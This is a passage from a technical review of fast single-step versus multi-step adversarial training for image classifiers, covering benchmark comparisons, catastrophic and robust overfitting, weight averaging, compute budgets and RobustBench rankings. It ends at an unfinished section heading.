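With so few runs, a difference must reach about 2.8 standard errors to pass the conventional 5% test. The gap on CIFAR-10 just passes, the gap on CIFAR-100 could be due to chance, and the Tiny-ImageNet result is a tie. Choosing the best of 17 or 18 single-step methods after seeing the scores also slightly favours single-step training.

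A tie with multi-step training is still a strong result for LIET, which took 33% of the time of averaged PGD training on CIFAR-100 and 40% on Tiny-ImageNet. However, its clean accuracy is lower. On CIFAR-100, LIET classifies 50.47% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 57.62% for averaged PGD training. The gap is 3.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-PGI, a 2022 method that starts each attack from earlier perturbations, has robust accuracy 0.35 points lower than LIET's and clean accuracy six points higher.

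NuAT is the strongest single-step method on CIFAR-10 but has the lowest score of any method, including plain FGSM, on both harder datasets, with 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet. GAT and FGSM-PCO score 49.15% and 48.52% on CIFAR-10 but about 11% on Tiny-ImageNet, where N-FGSM scores 18.79%. Pan and Yao conclude that the rankings broadly carry over between datasets, which is true of LIET and FGSM-PGI but not of NuAT, GAT or FGSM-PCO.

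### The Pareto frontier

Pan and Yao summarize the trade-off between training time and robustness with a Pareto frontier. A method is on the frontier if no other method beats it on one of these without being worse on the other. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-PGI is off the frontier because it reached 49.89% in 2,647 seconds, while LIET reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds.

Five methods are on the CIFAR-10 frontier: FGSM-RS-CS, FGSM-UAP (a 2024 method that starts from a perturbation shared by many images), LIET, NuAT and averaged PGD training. Comparing them shows what each extra point of robust accuracy requires.

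| Move | Extra accuracy (points) | Extra time (s) | Seconds per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS to FGSM-UAP | 0.80 | 728 | about 900 |
| FGSM-UAP to LIET | 0.55 | 53 | about 100 |
| LIET to NuAT | 0.11 | 332 | about 3,000 |
| NuAT to averaged PGD training | 0.39 | 4,090 | about 10,500 |

Gaining the last 0.39 points takes more than twice as long as the whole FGSM-RS-CS run. On CIFAR-100, the frontier consists of N-AAER, FGSM-RS-CS, LIET and averaged PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet, it consists of plain FGSM, FGSM-RS, N-FGSM, FGSM-UAP, FGSM-PGI and LIET. Averaged PGD training is not on the Tiny-ImageNet frontier because LIET scores 0.11 points higher.

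Small differences can decide which methods are on the frontier. FGSM-PGI misses the CIFAR-10 frontier by a tenth of a point and 41 seconds. Plain FGSM, with a score of 14.87%, is on the Tiny-ImageNet frontier only because it finished 19 seconds before FGSM-RS in a run of more than two hours.

The timings aren't precise enough to support such distinctions. FGSM-RS does everything plain FGSM does and also draws random noise, but its CIFAR-10 run was 94 seconds shorter. FGSM-RS-CS adds work to FGSM-RS, but it was 4% faster on CIFAR-10, 9% faster on CIFAR-100 and 23% slower on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao don't report the spread of the times or the type of GPU. On the CIFAR datasets, a difference of less than about 10% probably isn't meaningful.

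The recommendation of FGSM-RS-CS for small budgets holds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where FGSM-RS-CS beats N-FGSM by 0.9 and 1.3 points in about the same time. But on Tiny-ImageNet the two are equally robust, and FGSM-RS-CS takes 23% longer.

### Which PGD training did the fast methods beat?

Pan and Yao's main claim is that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less compute. Their tables include two kinds of PGD training, and whether the claim holds depends on which one is the baseline.

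| Single-step methods that score higher than | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training without averaging | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 11 of 17 |
| PGD training with averaging | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 1 of 17 |

Most single-step methods beat plain PGD training, and LIET does so by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10. Only LIET scores higher than averaged PGD training, and only on Tiny-ImageNet, where the difference is not statistically significant.

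Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but their table has separate rows for PGD training with and without it. Plain PGD training is probably the only method in the table that went without averaging. On CIFAR-10, it used slightly less memory than averaged PGD training, as it would without a second copy of the weights, while every single-step method used at least as much as averaged PGD training.

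If so, the plain row is an unfairly weak baseline. Its 44.33% is about what the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores under AutoAttack. Averaging adds 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, mostly because it counters robust overfitting, so comparing averaged single-step methods with unaveraged PGD training partly measures the effect of averaging. The fair comparison is with averaged PGD training, which the best single-step methods come close to at equal epochs but do not clearly surpass.

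### One recipe does not suit every method equally

A shared recipe removes differences in network and schedule, but each method still has its own settings, and Pan and Yao do not describe searching for the best values on each dataset. NuAT may be at the bottom of both tables because its nuclear-norm weight was badly chosen. Pan later built a method that combines NuAT's nuclear-norm penalty with a penalty on each image's squared change in scores. With the nuclear-norm weight at 4.0, his method scored 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet, which he describes as the same failure as NuAT's. Cutting the weight to about 1 raised these results to 26% and 20%.

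These grounds do not entirely excuse NuAT. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a rival fast method, argues that a method that needs tuning for each dataset and network defeats the purpose of low-compute training, and it uses one fixed set of hyperparameters throughout. By that standard, a method that fails with its default settings deserves a low score. Still, a single recipe tests how well each method's defaults suit that recipe, and it gives weaker evidence of how well the method could perform after a hyperparameter search.

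The recipe can also keep a method's reported score from falling when its training collapses. When Pan retrained plain FGSM under the benchmark's settings, catastrophic overfitting began between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds. The benchmark still reports 37.28% for plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, with a spread of only 0.30 points. The averaged weights lag behind the current ones, and the checkpoint rule can pick a model from before the average has deteriorated.

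Pan found 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs among the 63 runs in the benchmark's released training curves. In seven, the averaged weights never collapsed, and in the other four they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs whose timing Pan could recover. Anyone who averages weights and keeps the best checkpoint gets the same protection, but a high benchmark score doesn't mean that a method is stable without those two steps.

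The protection can also fail. When Pan trained his combined method on CIFAR-10 without further safeguards, two of four runs collapsed. The checkpoint rule selected models from those runs that scored about 7.5% under AutoAttack. In one collapsed run, PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images was still 59% at the end of training, so the validation check did not detect the collapse.

Three seeds are too few to measure how often a method collapses. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The same calculation for three runs gives 63%:

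$$1-0.05^{1/3}\approx 0.63$$

N-AAER, a 2023 method that penalizes abnormal adversarial examples, scored 47.38% on CIFAR-10 with a spread of 0.18 points. It is missing from Pan and Yao's Tiny-ImageNet table, but Pan's later Tiny-ImageNet table lists it with a mean of 8.74% and a standard deviation of 11.65 points. Those figures are consistent with two runs, one at about 17.0% and the other at 0.5%, the accuracy of random guessing among 200 classes.

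### Who ran the comparison

Pan and Yao developed LIET, CR Attack, FGSM-UAP and two variants of FGSM-UAP. Their methods make up four of the 18 single-step entries and include the best one on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They developed LIET under nearly the same schedule, length and averaging as the common recipe, so its default settings suit the test. They have released the code, configuration files and results, but no independent rerun seems to have appeared.

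Any bias towards LIET probably comes from researchers knowing their own methods best and choosing better settings for them. Nothing in the tables suggests that they tilted the results on purpose.

In a follow-up paper, Pan reused the benchmark's published scores for all the older methods without retraining them, and added his combined method. The method resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than eight points below its best. On CIFAR-10 it scored 50.45%, level with averaged PGD training. It scored 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, ahead of averaged PGD training by 0.25 and 0.70 points. The Tiny-ImageNet lead is about six standard errors, so it is much clearer than LIET's.

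The guard never fired on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the gains there come from the combined penalties. Pan chose the penalty weights separately for each dataset. His CIFAR-100 results list 32 runs with different settings and seeds, which took about 34 hours at his figure of 1.05 hours per run, compared with about two hours for one run of averaged PGD training. He reports AutoAttack scores for the trial settings, and if he also used those scores to choose the settings, the final score is somewhat optimistic. The multi-step baseline got no comparable search.

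### Equal epochs are not equal compute

Giving every method 100 epochs favours PGD training, though Pan and Yao do not state how many attack steps their version uses. Averaged PGD training took 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. The expected ratio is 4 with seven steps and 5.5 with ten, so the timings fit seven steps better.

The frontier therefore compares one long run of PGD training with runs of single-step methods that used a fraction of its compute. Averaged PGD training takes 70 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 and could also have been run on a smaller budget. The table shows how many epochs it could complete in the time each competing method takes to run 100, and how much accuracy it could lose from the shorter training before that method overtook it.

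| Rival | Time for 100 epochs (s) | Epochs of averaged PGD training in that time | Accuracy PGD training can lose (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 | 26 | 1.85 |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 | 28 | 2.72 |
| LIET | 2,605 | 37 | 0.50 |
| NuAT | 2,937 | 42 | 0.39 |

The benchmark has no such shorter runs, so it cannot show which method is best for someone with half an hour of GPU time. If PGD training lost one point when cut to 28 epochs, it would beat N-FGSM at equal time, but if it also lost one point at 37 epochs, LIET would beat it. The missing runs would be easy to add because the one-cycle schedule adjusts to any length and a 28-epoch run would take only 33 minutes.

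The comparison also lacks a multi-step method with fewer attack steps. PGD-2 training makes three passes per image, so 100 epochs should take about 2,900 seconds on CIFAR-10, roughly the same as NuAT. PGD-2 did well in the reruns by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, so an averaged PGD-2 row would help test whether the more elaborate single-step methods do better than taking a second step.

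## How does the comparison change with the length of training?

Pan and Yao's benchmark trained every method for 100 epochs. With more epochs, single-step training becomes more likely to collapse, while the robust accuracy of multi-step training peaks and then declines. A schedule that suits one can therefore put the other at a disadvantage in robustness or compute.

### Why short runs suit single-step training

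On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training collapses at a similar epoch across studies. The collapse came around epoch 23 of 30 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion, after epoch 19 in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), and between epochs 19 and 21 of 100 in Pan. The random start in FGSM-RS delays the collapse but doesn't rule it out. Wong and colleagues demonstrated FGSM-RS with runs of 15 and 30 epochs, and the shorter run ends before plain FGSM collapsed in any of these studies.

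Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, trained FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 for up to 100 epochs with 25 random seeds. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 50 and 75 and stopped each run when it collapsed. No run got past epoch 70. The runs that collapsed before the first learning rate cut did worse than a normal 30-epoch run. The rest did consistently better, judged by their best accuracy before the collapse. FGSM-RS could therefore have gained from longer training if it had stayed stable.

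*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) extends the test to 200 epochs and cuts the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. The table shows its results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds. The attack is PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Method, 200 epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 87.94% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 90.89% | 0.00% |
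| N-FGSM | 83.55% | 36.79% |
| PGD-2 training | 86.53% | 37.99% |

FGSM-RS has the highest clean accuracy in the table and no robustness. N-FGSM avoids this collapse, but both it and PGD-2 training have low robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 48.43% robust accuracy from PGD-2 training with the same network and the same kind of attack, after 30 epochs. The two papers may differ in other settings, but the longer PGD-2 run in the table used 600 passes per image instead of 90, and its robust accuracy was about ten points lower.

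The same pattern appears in single-step training with GradAlign. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained FGSM with GradAlign for up to 200 epochs without catastrophic overfitting, but training beyond 30 epochs slightly reduced robust accuracy on the test set.

*Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) presents AAER, a method that tries to prevent the collapse by penalizing abnormal examples, which are training images whose loss falls when the attack perturbs them. These examples are closely linked to the collapse. The penalty depends on how many there are and on how the attack changes the network's outputs for them. In Pan and Yao's 100-epoch runs, the N-AAER version was stable on CIFAR-10 but probably not on Tiny-ImageNet.

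### Repairing the collapse during training

Li and colleagues also found that a network can recover from a collapse. They compared a successful and a failed 30-epoch run of FGSM-RS, testing the network every 10 batches over the last five epochs. Robust accuracy dropped suddenly in both runs, but the successful one recovered within a few batches. Most researchers test once per epoch and would miss such a short drop. Li and colleagues concluded that the random start helps mainly by letting the network recover. Recovery becomes less likely late in training, when the learning rate is small and the network can fit the weak attack more closely.

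They used this to build a method that repairs the collapse:

1. Train with FGSM-RS, and every 20 batches measure accuracy under PGD on a random batch of validation images.
2. If accuracy has dropped by more than 10 percentage points since the last check, train with 10-step PGD for the next 20 batches.
3. Return to FGSM-RS once accuracy has recovered.

This allowed FGSM-RS to use the longer schedule with two learning-rate cuts. Li and colleagues also tried a warm-up version, which runs the repaired method for 70 epochs at a radius of 4/255, then switches to PGD training at 8/255 for a few epochs. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, and training time in minutes in brackets.

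| Dataset and network | PGD training | FGSM-RS, 30 epochs | FGSM-RS with repair | Warm-up, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 51.74% (166) | 46.14% (12) | 48.43% (28) | 53.09% (41) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 54.10% (998) | 46.36% (82) | 51.01% (143) | 55.13% (238) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 26.60% (1,014) | 27.50% (104) | 28.61% (185) | 28.88% (257) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 21.62% (2,100) | 19.96% (195) | 20.05% (331) | 21.82% (592) |

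Longer training with repair added 4.7 points on the large CIFAR-10 network, 2.3 on the small one and almost nothing on Tiny-ImageNet. The warm-up version beat full PGD training in all four settings and took about a quarter of the time. Some of its advantage comes from using a smaller radius early in training, which also raised PGD training from 51.74% to 52.14% on the small network.

These results use PGD, which can overstate the robustness of single-step models. However, Li and colleagues tested one network just after a repair against four attacks, including FAB, a component of AutoAttack. Its accuracy was between 38.68% and 41.05% under all four, so it was robust to more than the attack used to repair it.

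Pan's method, which resets the weights to their running average, checks for a collapse only once per epoch, so its trigger has to be set carefully. Over 600 epochs of healthy runs, accuracy under 10-step PGD never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse he observed, it fell by at least 9.6. He set the trigger between the two, at 8 points. On one seed, the run recovered with this trigger and finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a 10-point trigger, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.94%.

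### Why long runs hurt multi-step training

Rice and colleagues documented robust overfitting in a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run with a WideResNet, 10-step PGD and tenfold cuts in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked just after the first cut. From then to the end of the run, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

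The table gives each run's best robust accuracy and its average robust accuracy over the last five epochs. All the runs use PGD training except one, which uses TRADES.

| Dataset | Radius | Best | Final | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 55.0% | 49.4% | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
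| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain because Rice and colleagues continued training a published model instead of starting from scratch, and its robust accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch.

A lack of training images seems to be the main cause of robust overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that it disappears on CIFAR-10 when 500,000 images with machine-generated labels are added to the training set. Rice and colleagues saw no severe overfitting with a similar set, and their best PreActResNet-18 checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% without the extra images. Making the network smaller or larger did not remove the gap between the best and final checkpoints. Standard remedies such as stronger weight decay or training on images with patches cut out did no better than early stopping.

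Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't remove the problem either. All the smoother schedules that Rice and colleagues tried reached a lower peak robust accuracy than the schedule with sudden cuts. The cyclic schedule peaked near the end of training, so a short cyclic run can finish close to its best point without early stopping. With FGSM-RS, 50 cyclic epochs ended at 46.78% robust accuracy, slightly above the best checkpoint (46.3%) of a 200-epoch run with sudden cuts, which had to use a smaller attack step to avoid collapse. Extending a cyclic run to 300 epochs made both its best and its final checkpoint worse.

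### What early stopping does to claimed improvements

Early stopping also changes how much newer methods appear to improve on PGD training. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a large improvement over PGD training. Rice and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary PGD and kept its best checkpoint, which scored 57.7% under the same 20-step attack. Under their own, slightly stronger version of the attack, PGD training scored 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%.

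The published TRADES result relied on early stopping. The public code trained for 76 epochs and cut the learning rate at epoch 75. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES for 100 epochs, the best checkpoint came just after that cut. The published comparison therefore set TRADES near its peak against a baseline trained well past its own peak. Rice and colleagues argue that early stopping alone could match nearly all the improvements over PGD training published by then.

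Free training's early lead over PGD training was less than a point, and it may also have depended on an overfitted baseline. When Rice and colleagues reran the Mądry experiment, the best checkpoint scored eight points higher than the final one.

Free training doesn't seem to reach a similar peak partway through. Li and colleagues trained it with m = 8 for 25 sweeps through the data, or 200 passes per image, and its best accuracy came at the end. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet it scored 46.13%, about the same as 30 epochs of FGSM-RS, but took more than four times as long.

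### What weight averaging does and does not fix

Weight averaging makes the stopping point matter less. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that an averaged model reaches a higher peak than an ordinary one and stays near it for about 25 epochs. The averaged model also reaches about 50% accuracy under 40-step PGD early in training.

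Averaging the weights may help because it gives some of the benefit of combining several networks. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proposed averaging as a way to get this benefit without adversarially training several separate networks, which takes far too much compute. Another possible explanation is that the averaged weights lie in a flatter part of the loss surface, where small changes in the weights change the loss less. A flatter surface is associated with a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images.

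Averaging delays robust overfitting but doesn't prevent it. According to *MEAT* (2024), the averaged model's accuracy eventually falls about as fast as the ordinary model's, because late in training all the weights being averaged have overfitted. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, both versions of PGD training avoided this decline by keeping their best checkpoint, so the six-point gain from averaging on CIFAR-10 is a difference in peak accuracy.

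The evidence on weight averaging in single-step training is mixed. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found that adding ordinary weight averaging to FGSM-RS did not improve robustness. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) found that the averaged model can also collapse, because nearly all the weights it averages late in training come from after the collapse. The paper addresses this by giving less influence to updates made on poor adversarial examples. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs, however, the averaged weights usually stayed robust for longer than the current ones.

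The outcome probably depends on when the researcher takes the averaged model. With the benchmark's decay of 0.9995, weights from after a collapse make up half the average within about 1,400 updates, or less than four epochs.

Pan argues informally that averaging helps when a collapse comes from random drift, because the drifts partly cancel. If the drift continues in one direction, as he believes it does in plain FGSM training, the average follows it. With no limit on resets, his method reset a plain FGSM run 68 times in 100 epochs, and the run still failed.

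### A fair compute budget for multi-step training

A 200-epoch run of PGD training spends about half its compute after its best checkpoint, so comparing the full run with a short FGSM-RS run overstates the speedup. Li and colleagues found that the best checkpoint comes a few epochs after the learning rate drops, so the table assumes that training stops five epochs after the first drop. All rows use PreActResNet-18, and the last column compares each run with 30 epochs of FGSM-RS, which takes 60 passes per image.

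| Multi-step run | Epochs | Passes per image | Best robust accuracy | Compute relative to FGSM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, full schedule | 200 | 2,200 | 53.3% | 37 times |
| PGD-10, first cut at epoch 100, then stop | 105 | 1,155 | 53.3% | 19 times |
| PGD-10, first cut at epoch 60, then stop | 65 | 715 | 52.6% | 12 times |
| PGD-7, cyclic schedule | 40 | 320 | 50.69% | 5 times |

Rice and colleagues reported the first three accuracies. Wong and colleagues reported the last and used a stronger attack, so the gap between the last two rows is probably smaller than it looks. Moving the first cut from epoch 100 to epoch 60 reduces compute by more than a third and lowers peak accuracy by only 0.7 points.

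Li and colleagues' timings support the middle of this range. Their early-stopped PGD training took 13.5 times as long as 30 epochs of FGSM-RS and was 5.6 points more robust. Under a similar attack, it was also about one point more robust than Wong and colleagues' 40-epoch PGD-7 run, but it took 2.4 times as long on the same type of GPU. For most purposes, a budget of 40 to 65 epochs looks fairer to PGD training than one of 200. FGSM-RS is then 5 to 12 times as fast, but still less robust.

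Early stopping saves compute only if training ends early. Many papers report the best checkpoint from a completed run, which improves accuracy but still uses the full compute. Even someone who stops early has to train for a few epochs past the peak to be sure that accuracy is falling.

### Which checkpoint should count?

Early stopping can save a model from a single-step run that collapses, but the model is weak. Wong and colleagues checked for collapse on a batch of training images and, when they found it, kept the model from before the drop. All the runs in the table were planned to last 30 epochs.

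| FGSM variant | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| No random start, early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| Random start, step of 16/255, early stopping | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |

Judging by their training times, the early-stopped runs ended around epochs 19 and 22, before the cyclic schedule had lowered the learning rate to the small values at which a network usually makes its final gains. This probably explains why they lost about 14 points of clean accuracy and were six to seven points less robust than standard FGSM-RS.

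Multi-step training requires held-out images to decide when to stop. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set makes the final score too optimistic, because the test images have helped select the model. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) chose its best models by their test-set accuracy under 10-step PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose checkpoints on training images but tuned the strength of GradAlign on the test sets.

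Choosing when to stop on a validation set avoids the problem with little loss of accuracy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this. The PreActResNet-18 checkpoint they selected scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The bias from selecting on the test set was at most 0.2 points here, but it could be larger for single-step methods whose accuracy jumps around from epoch to epoch.

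Validating once per epoch adds at most about 10% to the compute of these methods, but more frequent checks add more. If Li and colleagues' check used 10 steps and a batch of the usual size, it added 10 passes to every 40 of training, or 25%.

Attacks with fewer steps can miss the collapse. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under a 3-step PGD attack rose to 86% during the collapse, while 10-step PGD broke the model. Pan also found that the main drop in robust accuracy took only about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. A check at the end of each epoch therefore usually finds the collapse after it has happened, so the trainer needs a saved copy of the earlier weights to restore.

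## Where do cheaply trained models stand on RobustBench?

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses the same attack to test robust image classifiers from many papers. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reaches 73.71% robust accuracy, while the models released with the early fast and free methods score between 41% and 45%. The training attack explains only a small part of that gap.

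### How the leaderboard works

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) has separate leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and for different kinds of image change. The relevant ones use the usual radius of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

A model must meet three conditions to enter RobustBench. Its gradients with respect to the image must generally be non-zero, it must always give the same output for the same image, and it must not run an optimization loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that violate these conditions often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. Networks trained with free or fast adversarial training usually meet all three.

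Researchers who submit a CIFAR-10 model run a script that measures its clean accuracy and its accuracy under the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images. Anyone can then submit a stronger attack, and the list ranks each model by its lowest known robust accuracy. The website also flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. One flagged entry, built on an already robust network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when the attacker added perturbations computed on the original network. In early 2024, the website listed no attack stronger than AutoAttack for any of the fast or free models discussed below.

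The RobustBench record for each model includes its network, its clean accuracy, the robust accuracy reported in its paper and whether it used extra training data. It has no field for epochs, attack steps or GPU time. Debenedetti and colleagues found the same omission in every robustness benchmark they reviewed. Five of the CIFAR-10 entries come from papers with "efficient" in the title, but the leaderboard gives no way to check how much compute was used to train those models.

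The ranks below come from the table of downloadable models in version 1.1.1 of the RobustBench software. According to Ecosyste.ms, the project's code last changed on 31 March 2025. Later submissions can lower a model's rank but don't change its AutoAttack score.

### The released fast and free models

The table compares the CIFAR-10 models trained with little compute with multi-step models and the top-ranked model. YOPO (You Only Propagate Once), a 2019 method, saves compute by restricting most of the attack's updates to the first layer of the network. Two models appear only on the longer website list, so they have no rank among the 76 downloadable ones.

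| Model | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% | website only |
| FGSM-RS, 2020 | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% | 74 |
| GradAlign, 2020 | PreActResNet-18 | 79.84% | 43.93% | 73 |
| YOPO, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.20% | 44.83% | 72 |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | website only |
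| PGD training, *Robustness* software library | ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 49.25% | 71 |
| Multi-step training, Addepalli and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 80.24% | 51.06% | 69 |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 64 |
| PGD training with early stopping, Rice and colleagues | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% | 62 |
| Leader, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1 |
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 76 |

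FGSM-RS and free training had both scored about 46% under the PGD attacks in their own papers.

The ranking among the models trained with little compute isn't very informative. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 44%, the margin of error for one model is about one point either way. YOPO, GradAlign and FGSM-RS are at most 1.6 points apart, and each score comes from a single released model, so the list doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. GradAlign's robust accuracy is 0.7 points higher than FGSM-RS's, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower.

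On ImageNet, FGSM-RS is the only one of the four methods with an entry.

| Model | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Rank of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | ResNet-50 | 55.62% | 26.24% | 28 |
| PGD training, 2020 | ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 25.32% | 29 |
| PGD training, *Robustness* software library | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% | 27 |
| PGD training, 2020 | ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 25 |
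| Leader | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | 1 |

Wong and colleagues had measured about 30% robust accuracy under PGD. On the same network, the best multi-step model beats FGSM-RS by 8.7 points in robust accuracy and 8.4 points in clean accuracy. The fast ResNet-50 is less than a point ahead of a smaller multi-step network, a ResNet-18. The multi-step models probably trained for much longer than the 15 epochs of the fast recipe, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the attack from that of training length.

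The CIFAR-10 table includes none of the newer single-step methods that did well in Pan and Yao's benchmark, such as N-FGSM, NuAT and LIET. NuAT's 50.10% in that benchmark would rank it 71st, four places above FGSM-RS. Averaged PGD training, with 50.49% on the same network, would also rank 71st.

### What separates the leaders from the cheap models

The entries can be arranged in a sequence from FGSM-RS to the leader, each differing from the one before in its network, data or training recipe.

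| Step | Network | Extra images | AutoAttack accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | PreActResNet-18 | none | 43.21% | |
| Multi-step training with strong augmentation | ResNet-18 | none | 52.48% | 9.3 |
| One million synthetic images | PreActResNet-18 | 1 million | 56.66% | 4.2 |
| More synthetic images | PreActResNet-18 | 100 million | 58.50% | 1.8 |
| Larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 66.10% | 7.6 |
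| Better image generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 4.6 |
| Larger network and more images | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% | 3.0 |

Only the first gain in the table comes from replacing single-step training, and the recipe changes there too. The other 21 points come from data, network size, better recipes and the compute that these require. The comparison of network sizes is the cleanest, because both rows come from the same 2021 paper and use the same number of synthetic images. A WideResNet-28-10 from that paper scored 63.38%, between the scores in those two rows.

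In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading model with more than 10²¹ floating-point operations. If one forward pass through PreActResNet-18 takes about 1.1 billion operations, a 30-epoch FGSM-RS run takes about 10¹⁶. The leading model therefore used around 100,000 times as much compute and scored 30 points higher.

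### Weak returns to compute

Debenedetti and colleagues studied how much robustness could improve with more compute. The best RobustBench score on CIFAR-10 had risen over six years from 44%, for the model of Mądry and colleagues, to 71% in 2023. To separate the causes of this rise, they trained 320 models, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours.

The models varied in six ways:

- four sizes of WideResNet
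- two activation functions
- PGD training or TRADES
- 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps
- 100 epochs without weight averaging, or 400 epochs with it
- with or without one million synthetic images

They then fitted a statistical model to predict a run's AutoAttack accuracy from its settings and checked it on the held-out 30% of runs. The most useful predictors were synthetic data, choice of loss and number of parameters. The number of attack steps, which mainly distinguishes fast from multi-step training, was not among the top three. This ranking reflects what helped prediction within these 320 runs, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of single-step and multi-step training.

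The loss and weight averaging made a large difference in training without synthetic images, but they mattered less, and network size mattered more, when synthetic images were added.

For the relation between compute and robustness, Debenedetti and colleagues divided their runs into 19 ranges of compute, kept the best run in each and fitted a power law:

$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times\text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

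With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise a model from 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 71% would take about 20 million times the compute. This estimate is very sensitive to the exponent, which is rounded to two decimals. An exponent of 0.015 would reduce the factor to about 75,000. With either exponent, compute alone can't explain the rise from 44% to 71%, so most of it must have come from better data and training recipes.

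The best model in one study reached only 60.14% accuracy. One of the researchers' setups copied a published WideResNet-70-16 recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, but their version scored 59.92%. They checked their code and settings, could not find the reason, and concluded that some leading techniques may depend on small details of the training setup. They used only CIFAR-10 and did not repeat runs, because larger experiments took too much compute. A 400-epoch run of 10-step TRADES on a very large WideResNet took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs.

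### Spending the compute better

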